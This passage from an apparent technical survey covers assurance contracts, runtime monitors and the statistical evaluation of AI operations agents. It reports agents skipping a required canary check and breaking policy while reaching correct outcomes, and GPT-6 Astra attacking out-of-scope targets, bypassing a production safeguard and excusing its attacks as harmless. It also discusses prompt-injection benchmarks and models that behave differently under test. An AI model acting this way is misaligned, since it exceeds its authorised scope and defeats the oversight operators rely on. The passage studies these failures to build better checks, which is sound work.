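2. Plan: the model lists the tool calls it wants to make, with their arguments.
3. Policy check: if the plan as a whole breaks policy, the run ends.
4. Tool check: a call to any tool outside $T_k$ ends the run.
5. Budget: the counters go up, and the run ends if one exceeds its limit.
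6. Gate: a call that can write must pass the gate. If it fails, the agent may suggest safer alternatives, but a person takes over.
7. Execution: the tool runs.
8. Record: the call and its result join the trace, and the agent updates its hypotheses.

If a team implemented the pseudocode literally, the stop rules would run only once per plan, so an agent with eight queries planned would finish all eight even if the second result contradicted the first. Running the stop rules after every result fixes this.

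The procedure takes the required evidence $R_k$ as an input but never uses it. A planner-executor's gate can still block a change until the evidence is present. An analyst never calls a write tool, so its gate never runs, and the analyst could return a diagnosis without comparing the two versions. The team should add an evidence check just before the agent returns its answer.

The pseudocode also puts drafting and executing tools in one write set. The agent would then need the engineer's approval before it could produce a draft for the engineer to review. The gate should cover only executing tools, as it does in the definition of satisfaction.

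A refusal ends the run before the recording step, so the trace has no entry for the refused call. But Bilal and colleagues want evaluators to count attempted violations separately from executed ones, so the software must also log each refused proposal with its verdict. Bilal and colleagues leave it to the implementer to define retries, parallel calls and tools that fail halfway.

### When the procedure may not end

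Bilal and colleagues guarantee termination only if the counters never go down, every limit is finite, and the stop rules fire when the agent reaches a limit. The clock outside the loop, which guards against endless empty plans, must also be able to abandon a call, because if a log search never returns, the procedure waits at the execution step, where it does not check the stop rules.

A clock ends the run, but perhaps only after 45 wasted minutes. Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu (2026), in *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration*, propose a test that can notice a stalled run sooner. They define a number $\Phi$ for the work that remains, for example the unresolved subtasks plus the pending approvals plus the active retries. A run has stalled if it hasn't terminated and

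$$\Phi(s_{t+1}) \ge \Phi(s_t) \quad \text{for every } t \text{ from } k \text{ to } k+w,$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $k$ is the step where the window starts and $w$ is the window's length. Suppose the checkout agent has three open questions and sends the same log query five times. $\Phi$ stays at 3, and with $w = 4$ the test fires after the fifth query. It would also fire on an agent that polls a healthy canary for five minutes, or one whose queries keep turning up new questions. The team would have to exempt the canary and choose $w$ from past incidents.

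### One trace, call by call

The trace below comes from an invented run on the checkout incident, under the planner-executor's contract. The alert fired at 14:12. For the later batches, the canary's figures are the metrics that justify the change.

| Call | Time | Action and result | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:13:00 | List deployments: version 212 on 18 of 20 machines since 14:00 | Permitted tool; read call 1 of 12 |
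| 2 | 14:13:20 | Look up version 211: in storage, can read current orders | Read call 2; rollback evidence present |
| 3 | 14:13:50 | Compare versions: 640 ms on 212, 210 ms on 211, over 2,700 requests on each | Read call 3; sample above 1,000 |
| 4 | 14:14:05 | Query database: no change since noon | Read call 4; first rival tested |
| 5 | 14:14:20 | Query traffic: 2,000 requests a minute, as usual | Read call 5; second rival tested |
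| 6 | 14:14:40 | Draft a rollback of 18 machines | Changes nothing; risk 0.53, so the engineer must approve |
| 7 | 14:15:30 | Roll back one machine: in service again at 14:16:30 | Approved at 14:15:20; oldest metrics 100 seconds old |
| 8 | 14:21:30 | Read canary: 214 ms over 488 requests in five minutes | Read call 6; canary still 12 requests short |
| 9 | 14:21:35 | Roll back eight machines | **Violation: the canary has not passed** |
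| 10 | 14:23:00 | Roll back the other nine, in batches of eight and one: objective met at 14:25 | Canary now above 500 requests; no new violation |

The agent watches the checkout for 30 minutes and finishes at 14:55, within its 45-minute limit. It found the right cause, picked the right remedy and repaired the shop. The trace still violates the contract, because the clause requires at least 500 requests before any further batch, and nothing the agent does after call 9 can undo the violation.

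The survey's procedure might have let call 9 through. It does not take rollout duties as a separate input, and a batch of eight passes the policy check and keeps enough machines in service. The team could stop the call by writing the canary rule into the gate. Having the gate compare each call with the bundle the engineer approved would also work, because the bundle specified 500 requests.

This verdict should stand, even though it will probably seem petty to readers because the canary would have passed about seven seconds later. An agent that may round 488 requests up to 500 can do the same with 400, because nobody has set a limit. The verdict should include the size of the breach, so that an auditor can tell a canary that was 12 requests short from one that never ran.

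A single score for the trace would hide the violation. Bilal and colleagues suggest a score that adds up how much each call narrowed the diagnosis, then subtracts the cost of each call and a penalty for any policy breach. If the six reads each add 1 point, the ten calls each subtract 0.1, and the violation subtracts 3, the trace scores 2, which looks like a modest success. For this reason, they want hard violations listed separately.

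### Blocking a call or finding it later

ContrAgent, the live monitor by Xiao and colleagues, would reject call 9 before the tool ran and return a message that identifies the broken contract and the step required first. The agent could then wait seven seconds and try again, and the final trace would satisfy the contract. ContrAgent removes rejected proposals from the trace it monitors, which keeps the counts correct. The team should store rejected proposals elsewhere so it can see whether an agent tries to skip the canary in every incident.

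A live monitor can judge a tool's result only after the tool has run. ContrAgent can withhold a bad result from the agent, but that doesn't undo what the tool did to the system. An auditor reading the record later can use facts that nobody had at 14:21, such as the discovery that a clock was wrong.

Replay can't show what the agent would have done after a blocked call. Xiao and colleagues replayed published runs of 22 models on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides hostile instructions in the material an agent's tools return, and marked where ContrAgent would have blocked a call. Wherever it would have, they counted the attack as stopped and the user's task as failed. Both are assumptions, since the agent might have finished the task another way or found another way to do harm.

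Replay also needs a record of everything the clauses refer to. Bilal and colleagues propose that the entry for each call include at least the tool's name and version, its arguments, the time, a pointer to the result and any error code. If the metrics store deletes detailed figures after 30 days, a pointer to them will then stop working. Paduraru and colleagues would keep only identifiers, hashes and redacted arguments, to avoid storing sensitive text. A hash can show that nobody altered the canary's result, but not that the result was 488. The checkout team should store the few numbers its clauses use and can hash the rest.

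"Replay" sometimes means running the agent again on a recorded incident, with software that returns the stored tool results. This is useful for testing a new prompt, but only until the agent makes a query that the first run didn't, because that query has no stored result.

### How ContrAgent did on written procedures

ContrAgent's most direct test of live blocking used SOPBench, a benchmark of standard operating procedures in seven customer-service domains, including a bank, a hotel and a library. Xiao and colleagues ran 40 tasks per domain on Google's gemini-2.5-flash, with three trials. Some tasks requested actions the procedure permits, and others requested actions it forbids. Success is the share of permitted tasks the agent completed, and safety is the share of forbidden tasks in which the forbidden action was blocked.

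| Condition | Success | Safety | Extra time per task (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure, no guard | 91% | 32% | None |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| Contracts | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

An agent can score 100 per cent on safety by refusing everything, but the contracts matched the judge's safety score with almost no loss of success. Prompting did worst on long procedures. With ten or more constraints, the prompted agent completed only 18 per cent of permitted tasks. On a weaker model, gemini-2.5-flash-lite, safety under prompting fell from 94 to 45 per cent. With contracts, safety stayed at 98 per cent, although success fell from 90 to 68 per cent.

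However, the benchmark suits the method because it supplies each procedure as a structured set of constraints, which Xiao and colleagues compiled into contracts. Company runbooks rarely come in that form, so a checkout team would first have the difficult task of deciding what its rules are.

A second result from the same benchmark is hard to reconcile with the first. When Xiao and colleagues replayed the contracts on recorded runs from 23 models, the contracts caught about 75 per cent of 5,435 unsafe runs. For gemini-2.5-flash, they caught only 54.7 per cent of 95 unsafe runs. At that rate, live enforcement should have raised safety from 32 to about 69 per cent, well below the 98 reported. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to rules that the library lacks. Correcting the readings of the trace raised detection only from 75.1 to 75.4 per cent, which supports this explanation. But they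 don't explain why missing rules did so little harm in the live runs. The recorded runs may contain a different mix of tasks. False alarms were rare in the replay, occurring in less than 1 per cent of safe runs for 19 of the 23 models and in 4.5 per cent at worst.

On AgentDojo, the contracts reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0 to 5.3 per cent across all 22 models. This version used no information about the attacks, but it took its list of legitimate targets partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which no operations team has during an incident. A version that learned from the recorded attacks reduced the share to 1.7 per cent on those same attacks, so that figure is weak evidence of how it would perform on new ones.

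Xiao and Liu, two of the three people who wrote the paper, list Sponsio Labs as an affiliation, and ContrAgent grew out of that company's open-source software. Nobody independent has repeated the tests. Gemini-2.5-flash, and the Claude 3.7 and GPT-4.1 used in other tests, date from 2025, and their makers have since replaced them. Newer models may follow a prompted procedure much better, which would narrow the gap between prompting and contracts. In the recorded runs, GPT-5 produced 14 unsafe traces, compared with 417 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

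### Monitors and model judges

A deterministic monitor always gives the same verdict on the same trace, and anyone can inspect the formula behind it. On SOPBench, ContrAgent checked between 38 and 65 contracts in about 0.1 milliseconds per call. A model judge may change its verdict when someone rewords the prompt, and text planted in a ticket can influence the judge as well as the agent.

A judge can block too much or too little. The one on SOPBench blocked far too much. He et al. tested a judge that blocked too little, using the NeMo Guardrails toolkit to have Claude Opus 4.6 judge each action. On airline tasks, 82 per cent of runs were free of violations both with and without the judge. In both studies, the people who configured the judge were proposing a rival method, and a more careful prompt might have produced better results.

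Judges have an advantage where harm depends on what a text means. On R-Judge, a collection of 571 records of agents at work, each labelled safe or unsafe, ContrAgent found 87 per cent of the unsafe records, and 97 per cent of its alarms were correct. Its combined score beat GPT-4o used as a judge and slightly exceeded the human baseline. AgentAuditor, a more elaborate judge that looks up similar past cases before deciding, scored higher still.

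Bilal and colleagues would use judges to assess structure and readability, but never as the only measure. For the checkout, a judge could read the agent's handover note and flag it if it seems overconfident. The judge shouldn't be able to approve a rollback that the gate has blocked.

### Correct outcomes reached by forbidden procedure

Most benchmarks score the final state. On τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in retail, airlines and telecoms, an agent passes if the database ends up as it should. Xiao and colleagues replayed 4,464 recorded runs from four models and asked how often the agent also followed the written policy. They used a strict measure, under which a task counts only if the agent succeeds in all four attempts. The results for Claude 3.7 look devastating at first:

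| Domain | Correct outcome in all four attempts | Also no violation | Same, without one formatting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 59.6% | 0% | 59% |
| Airline | 36.0% | 0% | 26% |
| Telecom | 25.4% | 0% | 19% |

All three policies forbid the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same turn. Claude 3.7 broke this rule in 97 to 99 per cent of the runs it passed. Without the rule, retail shows almost no gap between outcome and procedure. Gaps of about 10 and 6 percentage points remain in the other two domains, much smaller than with the rule included.

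Other models broke more important rules. In telecom, o4-mini acted before looking up the customer's data usage in 46 per cent of the runs it passed, which is similar to rolling back the checkout before comparing the versions. It achieved four correct outcomes on 26.3 per cent of tasks, but on 12.3 per cent when it also had to follow the policy.

A team that reports "no run satisfied the contract" should therefore say which clause failed. If the checkout contract banned progress notes in the same message as a tool call, an agent with that harmless habit could fail on every run, and the report would not distinguish it from an agent that skips canaries.

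### Results from Soteria and Agent Behavioral Contracts

The gap between outcome and procedure also appears in newer models. He and colleagues tested Soteria, which verifies a plan before the run and monitors the calls during it, on 207 tasks with four models. The tasks came from the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench and from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with many tools. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four:

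| Benchmark | No guard: completed | No guard: completed without violation | Best other guard | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50 tasks) | 64.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail (114 tasks) | 53.5% | 46.5% | 38.6% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon (43 tasks) | 30.2% | 11.6% | 9.3% | 18.6% |

The last two columns count only tasks completed without a violation. On Toolathlon, the unguarded agent broke a rule in more than half of the tasks it completed. One Toolathlon rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it, much as the checkout contract requires looking at the canary.

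Soteria recorded no violations with any model on any benchmark, but the same formulas that scored the runs also blocked the calls. The result therefore shows only that the monitor enforces its formulas, some of which He and colleagues corrected during their audit. The gains in completed tasks are stronger evidence, because blocking alone could easily have lowered the number completed. But these gains come from one attempt per task, and each airline task counts for two percentage points.

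Verifying the plan raised success less than adding the monitor did. On the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, an unverified plan gave 44 per cent success. Verification raised this to 46, and reusable sub-plans to 50. Adding the monitor raised it to 60 and removed the remaining 12 violations. With Gemini 3 Flash, verifying the plan didn't change success, while the monitor raised it from 38 to 62 per cent. Planning increased the cost of an airline task with Opus 4.6 from 32 to 80 cents, because Soteria writes a new plan at every turn of a conversation. On Toolathlon, where one plan is enough, the cost per task fell from 97 to 43 cents.

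Bhardwaj tested Agent Behavioral Contracts in 1,980 sessions with seven models from six vendors, on a benchmark of 200 scenarios he built for the purpose. Agents with contracts detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that agents without contracts missed. The agents without contracts had no monitor to detect violations, so this mostly shows that soft violations are common. Compliance with hard constraints ranged from 88 to 100 per cent. Recovery ranged from 17 to 100 per cent across the models, and only the frontier models always recovered. A contract that tolerates brief lapses therefore needs a test of whether the model in use recovers. Bhardwaj works at the consultancy Accenture and has a patent pending on the framework.

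He and colleagues included the framework among their baselines, and its effect varied a great deal. On airline tasks, it raised the share of runs without violations from 64 to 90 per cent with GPT-5.4-mini, but the share fell from 58 to 52 per cent with Claude Haiku 4.5. A competitor ran this test and scored it with its own formulas, but it's the closest the framework has had to an outside check.

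None of these experiments involved a running network or cloud service. The need for an earlier check probably applies there too, since a rollback needs one just as a refund does. But a checkout's response times, unlike customer records, change by themselves between the check and the action.

### Provoking violations with faults

An agent may satisfy its contract for months because nothing has gone wrong around it. Paduraru and colleagues propose deliberately disrupting its interactions with the services it calls, the documents it retrieves and the memory it shares with other agents. A service might time out, return an incomplete answer or serve old data from a cache. The tester gives each disturbance a weight and limits the total, then searches for a small, realistic set of disturbances that makes the agent violate a contract.

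For the checkout, a tester might start by delaying the canary's metrics by 20 seconds. If the agent waits, the tester could also halve the reported request count or put an outdated runbook among the search results. When a clause fails, the tester records the schedule of faults, the clause, and the first step that broke it. After changing the prompt or the gate, the team can repeat the schedule to see whether the repair works.

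Small disturbances are more useful here than large ones, because a 20-second delay happens every week, and nobody learns much from an agent that fails when every service is down at once. Paduraru and colleagues also want to measure containment, which for the checkout would mean how often the gates stop a confused agent before it changes a machine. They describe the method and its measures but report no experiments, so nobody knows yet how many faults it takes to find a typical violation.

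### Clauses a monitor cannot decide

Some clauses depend on meaning. A monitor can confirm that the agent's report cites call 3, but not that the report describes call 3 fairly, or that the handover note mentions the most important doubt. The unsafe records that ContrAgent missed in R-Judge were of this kind. On AgentDojo, 82 per cent of the attacks it missed involved no malicious tool call. Some of these attacks only distracted the agent from its task, and others caused harm through its written reply.

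Other clauses need facts that the trace doesn't contain, like the database rules that Xiao and colleagues left out for τ²-bench. An operations team can often add such facts to the trace. If the clause is "nobody else is deploying to the checkout", the gate can query the deployment system just before the rollback and record the result. This requires an extra call, and a colleague could still start a deployment a second later unless the system also locks the service.

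The trace also doesn't show how the model arrived at a value. ContrAgent recognises untrusted data by matching text, so it can spot a machine name copied from a ticket. But if the ticket refers to "the machines in the second rack" and the model works out their names, ContrAgent finds no match. A safer gate compares each name with the deployment system's own list, wherever the model got the name.

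Some facts can't be checked because no system records them. For example, the log can show that the engineer approved the bundle 15 seconds after opening it, but not whether they read it.

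## Estimating how often an agent satisfies its contract

Before the checkout team gives its agent the rollback tool, it wants to know how often the agent will satisfy the planner-executor's contract over many incidents. That is a probability,

$$p_k = \Pr_{I \sim D}\big[\sigma(I) \models C_k\big],$$

where $I$ is an incident drawn from a distribution $D$, and $\sigma(I)$ is the trace the agent leaves when it works on $I$. The violation rate is $q = 1 - p_k$. Chance enters twice, because the team can't choose the next incident and because a language model may act differently on the same incident from one run to the next.

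### The incidents behind the number

Changing $D$ can affect the result as much as changing the agent. Suppose the agent satisfies its contract in 99 per cent of runs when the new version is at fault, 90 per cent when the database is, and 80 per cent during a surge in traffic. If these causes account for 70, 20 and 10 per cent of slow checkouts, $p_k$ is 95.3 per cent. A test set with equal numbers of each gives 89.7 per cent for the same agent. Bilal and colleagues therefore want evaluators to declare the distribution and to report results separately by severity, type of change and missing telemetry. With separate results, the team can recalculate $p_k$ before a sale to account for more frequent surges.

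The risk budget $\epsilon$ limits the chance that a single action violates the contract, whereas $p_k$ describes a whole run. Rolling back 18 machines takes four actions, a canary and three batches. If each action has a 0.1 per cent chance of violating the contract, the chance of a violation during the run can be as high as 0.4 per cent.

### How many clean runs a claim needs

Suppose the team wants to claim that $q$ is below 0.1 per cent, and has seen no violations at all. If $q$ were exactly 0.1 per cent and the runs were independent, $n$ runs would all be clean with probability $0.999^n$. The team needs $n$ to be large enough that such luck would occur at most 5 per cent of the time:

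$$0.999^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2994.2.$$

An agent needs 2,995 runs without a violation to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it violates its contract less than once in a thousand runs. The 95 per cent confidence means that an agent with a violation rate of one in a thousand or higher would pass this test at most one time in 20.

| Clean runs, no violations | Violation rate ruled out at 95% confidence |
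|---|---|
| 59 | 5% or more |
| 299 | 1% or more |
| 2,995 | 0.1% or more |
| 29,956 | 0.01% or more |

If the checkout slows down after a deployment twice a month, collecting 2,995 real incidents would take about 125 years, so most runs have to be tests. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of repair tasks on running applications, reports an average model cost of $3.28 per attempt for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At that price, 2,995 runs would cost about $9,800. If each run took the full 45 minutes, running them on 50 copies of the checkout would take about two days.

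A single violation raises the requirement to 4,742 runs. The team can't simply extend a 2,995-run test to 4,742 after seeing a violation, because that gives the agent two chances to pass. An agent with a true violation rate of 0.1 per cent would then pass 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5. The team can use a stopping rule if it fixes the rule in advance and accounts for it in the calculation. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published a tool, optstop, that keeps an evaluation running where uncertainty is high and stops it once the estimates are precise or stable enough.

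The calculation also assumes that the monitor catches every violation. If it misses one in four at random, about as often as ContrAgent missed unsafe runs in one replay, the team needs 3,993 clean runs. If the monitor always misses one kind of violation because no clause covers it, more runs won't reveal it.

### Runs that fail together

The team could reach 3,000 runs much more easily by running the agent 150 times on each of 20 incidents. (*Incident-Arena* also has 3,000 trials on 20 tasks, but they are divided among ten models.) But two runs on the same incident are likely to have the same outcome. If the agent misreads a dashboard in one run, it may misread it in all 150.

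Statisticians estimate the loss with an effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of runs per incident and $\rho$ the correlation between two runs on the same incident. With $m = 150$ and a modest $\rho$ of 0.1, 3,000 runs are worth about 189. A clean record would then rule out only violation rates above 1.6 per cent. In the extreme case, where an incident always goes the same way, the team has 20 observations and can rule out only rates above 14 per cent. If it uses 1,000 incidents with three runs each and $\rho$ is still 0.1, the effective size is 2,500. Writing new incidents is slow work for engineers, and this limits the evidence long before the model's bill does.

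Different incidents can also share a cause. In one cyber evaluation, AISI found 19 actions outside the permitted scope in 10 of the 122 runs. One run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol contained two, and nine runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 contained the other 17. Treating the 19 actions as independent failures would exaggerate the number of bad runs. The overall rate of 8 per cent is also a poor estimate for either model, since the rate was about 21 per cent for Mythos 5 (9 of 43 runs) and 3 per cent for Sol (1 of 35). Runs with different models could also fail for the same reason. OpenAI reports that the prompt named several systems as out of scope while the agents had live internet access, so any run could act outside the scope without being blocked.

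For rates above zero, Bilal and colleagues recommend a bootstrap by incident. The evaluator draws incidents at random with replacement, keeps all the runs on each incident together, recalculates the rate, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results gives the interval. This method fails when the record has no violations, because every resample also has none. The team must then use the exact bound, with the number of incidents as a cautious value for $n$.

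### Rolling back harmful and healthy canaries

Bilal and colleagues work through two invented examples that show what to report besides $p_k$. In the first, a network agent rolls out a change to access rules 40 times in a sandbox. The testers have planted a fault in 20 of the canaries and left 20 healthy. Rollback fires in 18 of the harmful cases and 2 of the healthy ones. The exact 95 per cent intervals, which come directly from the binomial distribution, are wide:

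| Canaries | Rolled back | Rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 18 of 20 | 90% | 68.3% to 98.8% |
| Healthy | 2 of 20 | 10% | 1.2% to 31.7% |

The system might therefore miss almost a third of harmful canaries. The intervals also apply only to this change on this emulated network.

The overall rollback rate, 20 of 40, is not a useful measure because it depends on how many faults the testers planted. Real canaries are mostly healthy. If 5 per cent of the shop's changes are harmful, 1,000 canaries would include 50 harmful changes and 950 healthy ones. Rollback would catch 45 of the harmful changes and undo 95 of the healthy ones. About two thirds of all rollbacks would then reverse good changes, and engineers might start ignoring them. Recovery also requires a triggered rollback to finish, so Bilal and colleagues want evaluators to report how many rollbacks finished and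 how long they took.

### Stopping too often or too rarely

The second example tests diagnosis on 100 replayed incidents. Half contain enough evidence to identify the cause. In the other half, the testers have removed something essential, for instance the request traces. The agent stops or escalates in 42 of the 50 cases with insufficient evidence (84 per cent, exact interval 70.9 to 92.8) and in 6 of the 50 with sufficient evidence (12 per cent, interval 4.5 to 24.3). The stop score is the difference between the two rates:

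$$\frac{42}{50} - \frac{6}{50} = 0.72.$$

The score ranges from −1 to 1, and an agent that always stops or never stops scores 0. Agents that behave very differently can score 0.72. One might stop in all 50 hopeless cases but also in 14 solvable ones, which would wake an engineer needlessly in more than a quarter of the solvable cases. Another might never stop in a solvable case but continue without evidence in 14 hopeless ones. The two rates should therefore always be reported with the score.

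The agent violated $R_k$ in the eight cases where it continued without the required evidence, but it probably violated no part of the contract in the six where it gave up too soon.

An agent could complete 2,995 clean runs without repairing anything. If its only action, whatever the alert, were to wake the engineer with a short note, it would never propose a change. It would therefore satisfy nearly every clause of the planner-executor's contract, provided the evidence clause is conditional. Only the audit duty would require any work, and the note may be enough to fulfill it.

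The table compares it with the agent from the survey's example and with one that never hands over. The comparison assumes that the evidence clauses are conditional and that no other violations occur.

| Agent | Satisfied the contract | Gave a diagnosis when the evidence sufficed | Stop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always hands over | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 |
| Survey's example | 92 of 100 | 44 of 50 | 0.72 |
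| Never hands over | 50 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 0 |

Ranking agents by the first column alone would favour the useless agent, and ranking them by the second alone would favour the reckless one. A team should report the satisfaction rate together with completion, which is the share of solvable incidents that the agent resolved without a violation.

### What each kind of test can show

Bilal and colleagues arrange tests in five steps of increasing realism. The last column applies their scheme to the checkout contract.

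| Step | Checkout example | Clauses it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Ask the model what it would check first | None, because there is no trace |
| Replay of tool calls | Give it the stored results of an old incident | Tools, evidence, number of calls, stop rules |
| Sandbox | Let it roll back a simulated checkout | The same, plus gates and simple rollback rules |
| Live testbed | Inject faults into a running copy with artificial customers | The same, plus time limits and invariants during a change |
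| Canary with rollback | Let it change one production machine under supervision | The whole contract, including approval and recovery deadlines |

Replay usually returns its answers immediately, so it can't test whether metrics were still fresh when the agent acted. A sandbox can test whether rollback fires at the right threshold, as in the example with 40 canaries, but live metrics may arrive too late for the rollback rule to work.

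Testers can also make the lower steps too easy. Incident archives contain many near-duplicates because the same alerts recur and engineers document the same repairs again. If an agent has seen one copy, the other doesn't test its ability to diagnose the problem. Bilal and colleagues recommend dividing these archives by date and checking for overlap. They also suggest that a test is probably too easy if the agent acts more freely when telemetry is missing or contradictory.

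### Current benchmark results

*ITBench* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the usual starting point for operations benchmarks. Its preprint reported that agents resolved 13.8 per cent of site reliability tasks, the kind of work the checkout agent does. The published version, which included more scenarios, reported 11.4 per cent. The models tested have long been superseded.

Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) uses 59 tasks derived from the same project. An agent searches a stored snapshot of an incident and names the components that caused it. An attempt scores zero if it misses any true cause. Otherwise, it scores the share of named components that were true causes, so naming one right and one wrong component earns 50 per cent. When the benchmark appeared in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47 per cent. On the later leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*,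 GPT-5.6 Sol leads with 56.2 per cent. These scores are not directly comparable with the original benchmark's 13.8 per cent, because the original also included repairs and scored answers differently.

Longer investigations didn't help much. At the launch, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns and scored 30 per cent, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns and scored 46 per cent. Models that investigated longer tended to add symptoms to their list of causes.

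A correct diagnosis doesn't ensure a valid repair. Fu and colleagues cite a study, R2Act, in which between 39.5 and 62 per cent of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid recovery action. Benchmarks that let agents repair a running system are therefore closer to what the contract needs, but they check the repair in different ways. AIOpsLab passes a repair if every service is up afterwards. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) adds two unrelated disturbances every five minutes and scores diagnosis and repair both separately and together. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judges the diagnoses and also powers some of the agents tested, so it may pass answers too readily when they resemble its own.

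*Incident-Arena* has the most demanding repair check of these. After the agent declares it has finished, software measures response times, errors and throughput for three minutes under fresh traffic. A second set of checks restarts the service or triggers the fault again, and fails any agent that changed something outside its permitted scope or damaged protected data. The best configuration, GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest reasoning setting, passed about 65 per cent of its 60 trials. The exact confidence interval would be about 52 to 77 per cent if the trials were independent, but they aren't, because each task appears three times. Averaged over all settings, Astra passed 59 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54 per cent, a gap too small to rank them with only 20 tasks.

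Many of the failures came after the agent had found the right repair. Agents carried out every action of the reference solution in 1,638 trials but passed only 966 of them. In 340 of the failed trials, the repair was correct but the system hadn't recovered when the agent declared success, often because a backlog remained. In another 329, the agent failed a safety check, typically by making a further change that spoiled its own repair.

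Waiting longer before declaring success does not by itself make an agent more likely to pass. Agents that declared success within two minutes of their last correct action passed 72 per cent of the time, and those that took ten minutes or more passed 19 per cent. Hard tasks explain only part of this difference, since the pattern also appeared within most individual tasks. Agents that took longer often used the time to change something else. The 30-minute watch in the checkout contract should therefore lock the agent's execute tools, and the deployment software should determine whether the service has recovered. From the lowest reasoning setting to the highest, the pass rate for eight models rose from 39.2 to 43.8 per cent, which is within the margin of error, while the cost per trial more than doubled.

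These scores don't estimate $p_k$, because the benchmarks don't test a written contract with gates, budgets and approvals. They also leave out half of the survey's protocols. In Fu and colleagues' comparison of 13 benchmarks, only one fully includes incidents where the right action is to change nothing, and it uses recorded data. Benchmarks that run on live systems therefore do little to penalise an agent that always changes something. Human results are also rare, but DBA-Bench, a set of database repairs that Fu and colleagues cite, reports that human administrators repaired 93.4 per cent of cases safely, compared with 17.9 per cent for the best automated system.

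Bilal and colleagues would judge closed-loop controllers on stability over a long period rather than on single incidents, which requires a different kind of test. *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark built around continuous operation and a stream of changes, is a step towards such a test.

### Whether behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in service

A test that AISI published on 28 September 2026 shows how much a violation rate depends on the situation. AISI placed a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulated security exercise and watched whether it attacked targets outside the exercise. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that others install. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed one in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra still occasionally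 completed one after AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope.

Three test conditions limit what an operations team can conclude. Nothing real was at stake, and the model may have noticed this, which AISI considers the main limitation. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. When Astra asked for permission, it received an automated reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. Under an assurance contract, that reply would not have counted as approval. The 29.2 per cent is therefore closer to a rate of attempts than to the rate at which an agent behind an approval gate would violate its contract.

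OpenAI's own simulation gave very different results. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated deployment tasks, a rate of about 0.06 per cent. In one flagged case, it modified a deployment script to bypass a production safeguard. Sol received 73 flags, so Astra did better than Sol in this test, although it had done worse in AISI's.

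If the tasks were independent and each flag marked a separate task, OpenAI's sample would be easily large enough to support a claim that the rate is below 0.1 per cent. It still wouldn't predict AISI's findings, because the two organisations tested different situations and counted different events. A larger sample narrows the interval around the rate for one distribution but provides no information about another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also acknowledges that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

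A model that recognises a test could behave better because it expects a grade, or worse because it believes nobody can be hurt. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that Astra sometimes justified its attacks by claiming they were not dangerous. So the team can't correct for test awareness by assuming that the agent always behaves better in tests. To look for a difference, the team could have the agent investigate real incidents and draft changes with its execute tools disabled, then compare those traces with test traces of similar incidents. If the agent reads three sources before drafting a rollback in tests but only one in service, the test results don't apply to service. This comparison can't cover what the agent does once its actions have effects.

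OpenAI later shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that this was because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision was sensible, but it means nobody will find out how often that version would have overstepped in ordinary use. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra.

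Tests are more reliable grounds for refusing authority than for granting it. If the checkout agent skips the canary in a realistic test, the team knows that this can happen and can withhold the tool without knowing the exact rate. A clean result supports a claim only about the conditions of the test, which may not be what the testers intended. In a later AISI exercise, GPT-6.2 Astra broke through a simulated company network in all 12 runs, but Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error had given the model more initial access than planned, a kind of mistake that confidence intervals don't account for.

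### Where testing runs out

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that testing alone is not enough for anything beyond everyday risks. They define assurance as having good reasons to believe that a harmful behaviour will not occur, or will occur only very rarely, such as once in a million demands. For critical computer-controlled systems, the usual target is less than one failure in a billion.

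Showing that an agent fails less than once in a million runs takes about three million clean runs. At 45 minutes each, these would occupy 1,000 copies of the checkout for three months. For one failure in a billion, the runs would occupy the same copies for more than 250 years. Engineers of conventional critical systems make up for what testing can't show with a near-complete understanding of how the system works and what could go wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such an understanding infeasible for machine learning, because developers arrive at a model's behaviour by experiment and can't follow its internal workings in enough detail. They would place as little trust as possible in the model and surround it with simpler guards that engineers can understand and check.

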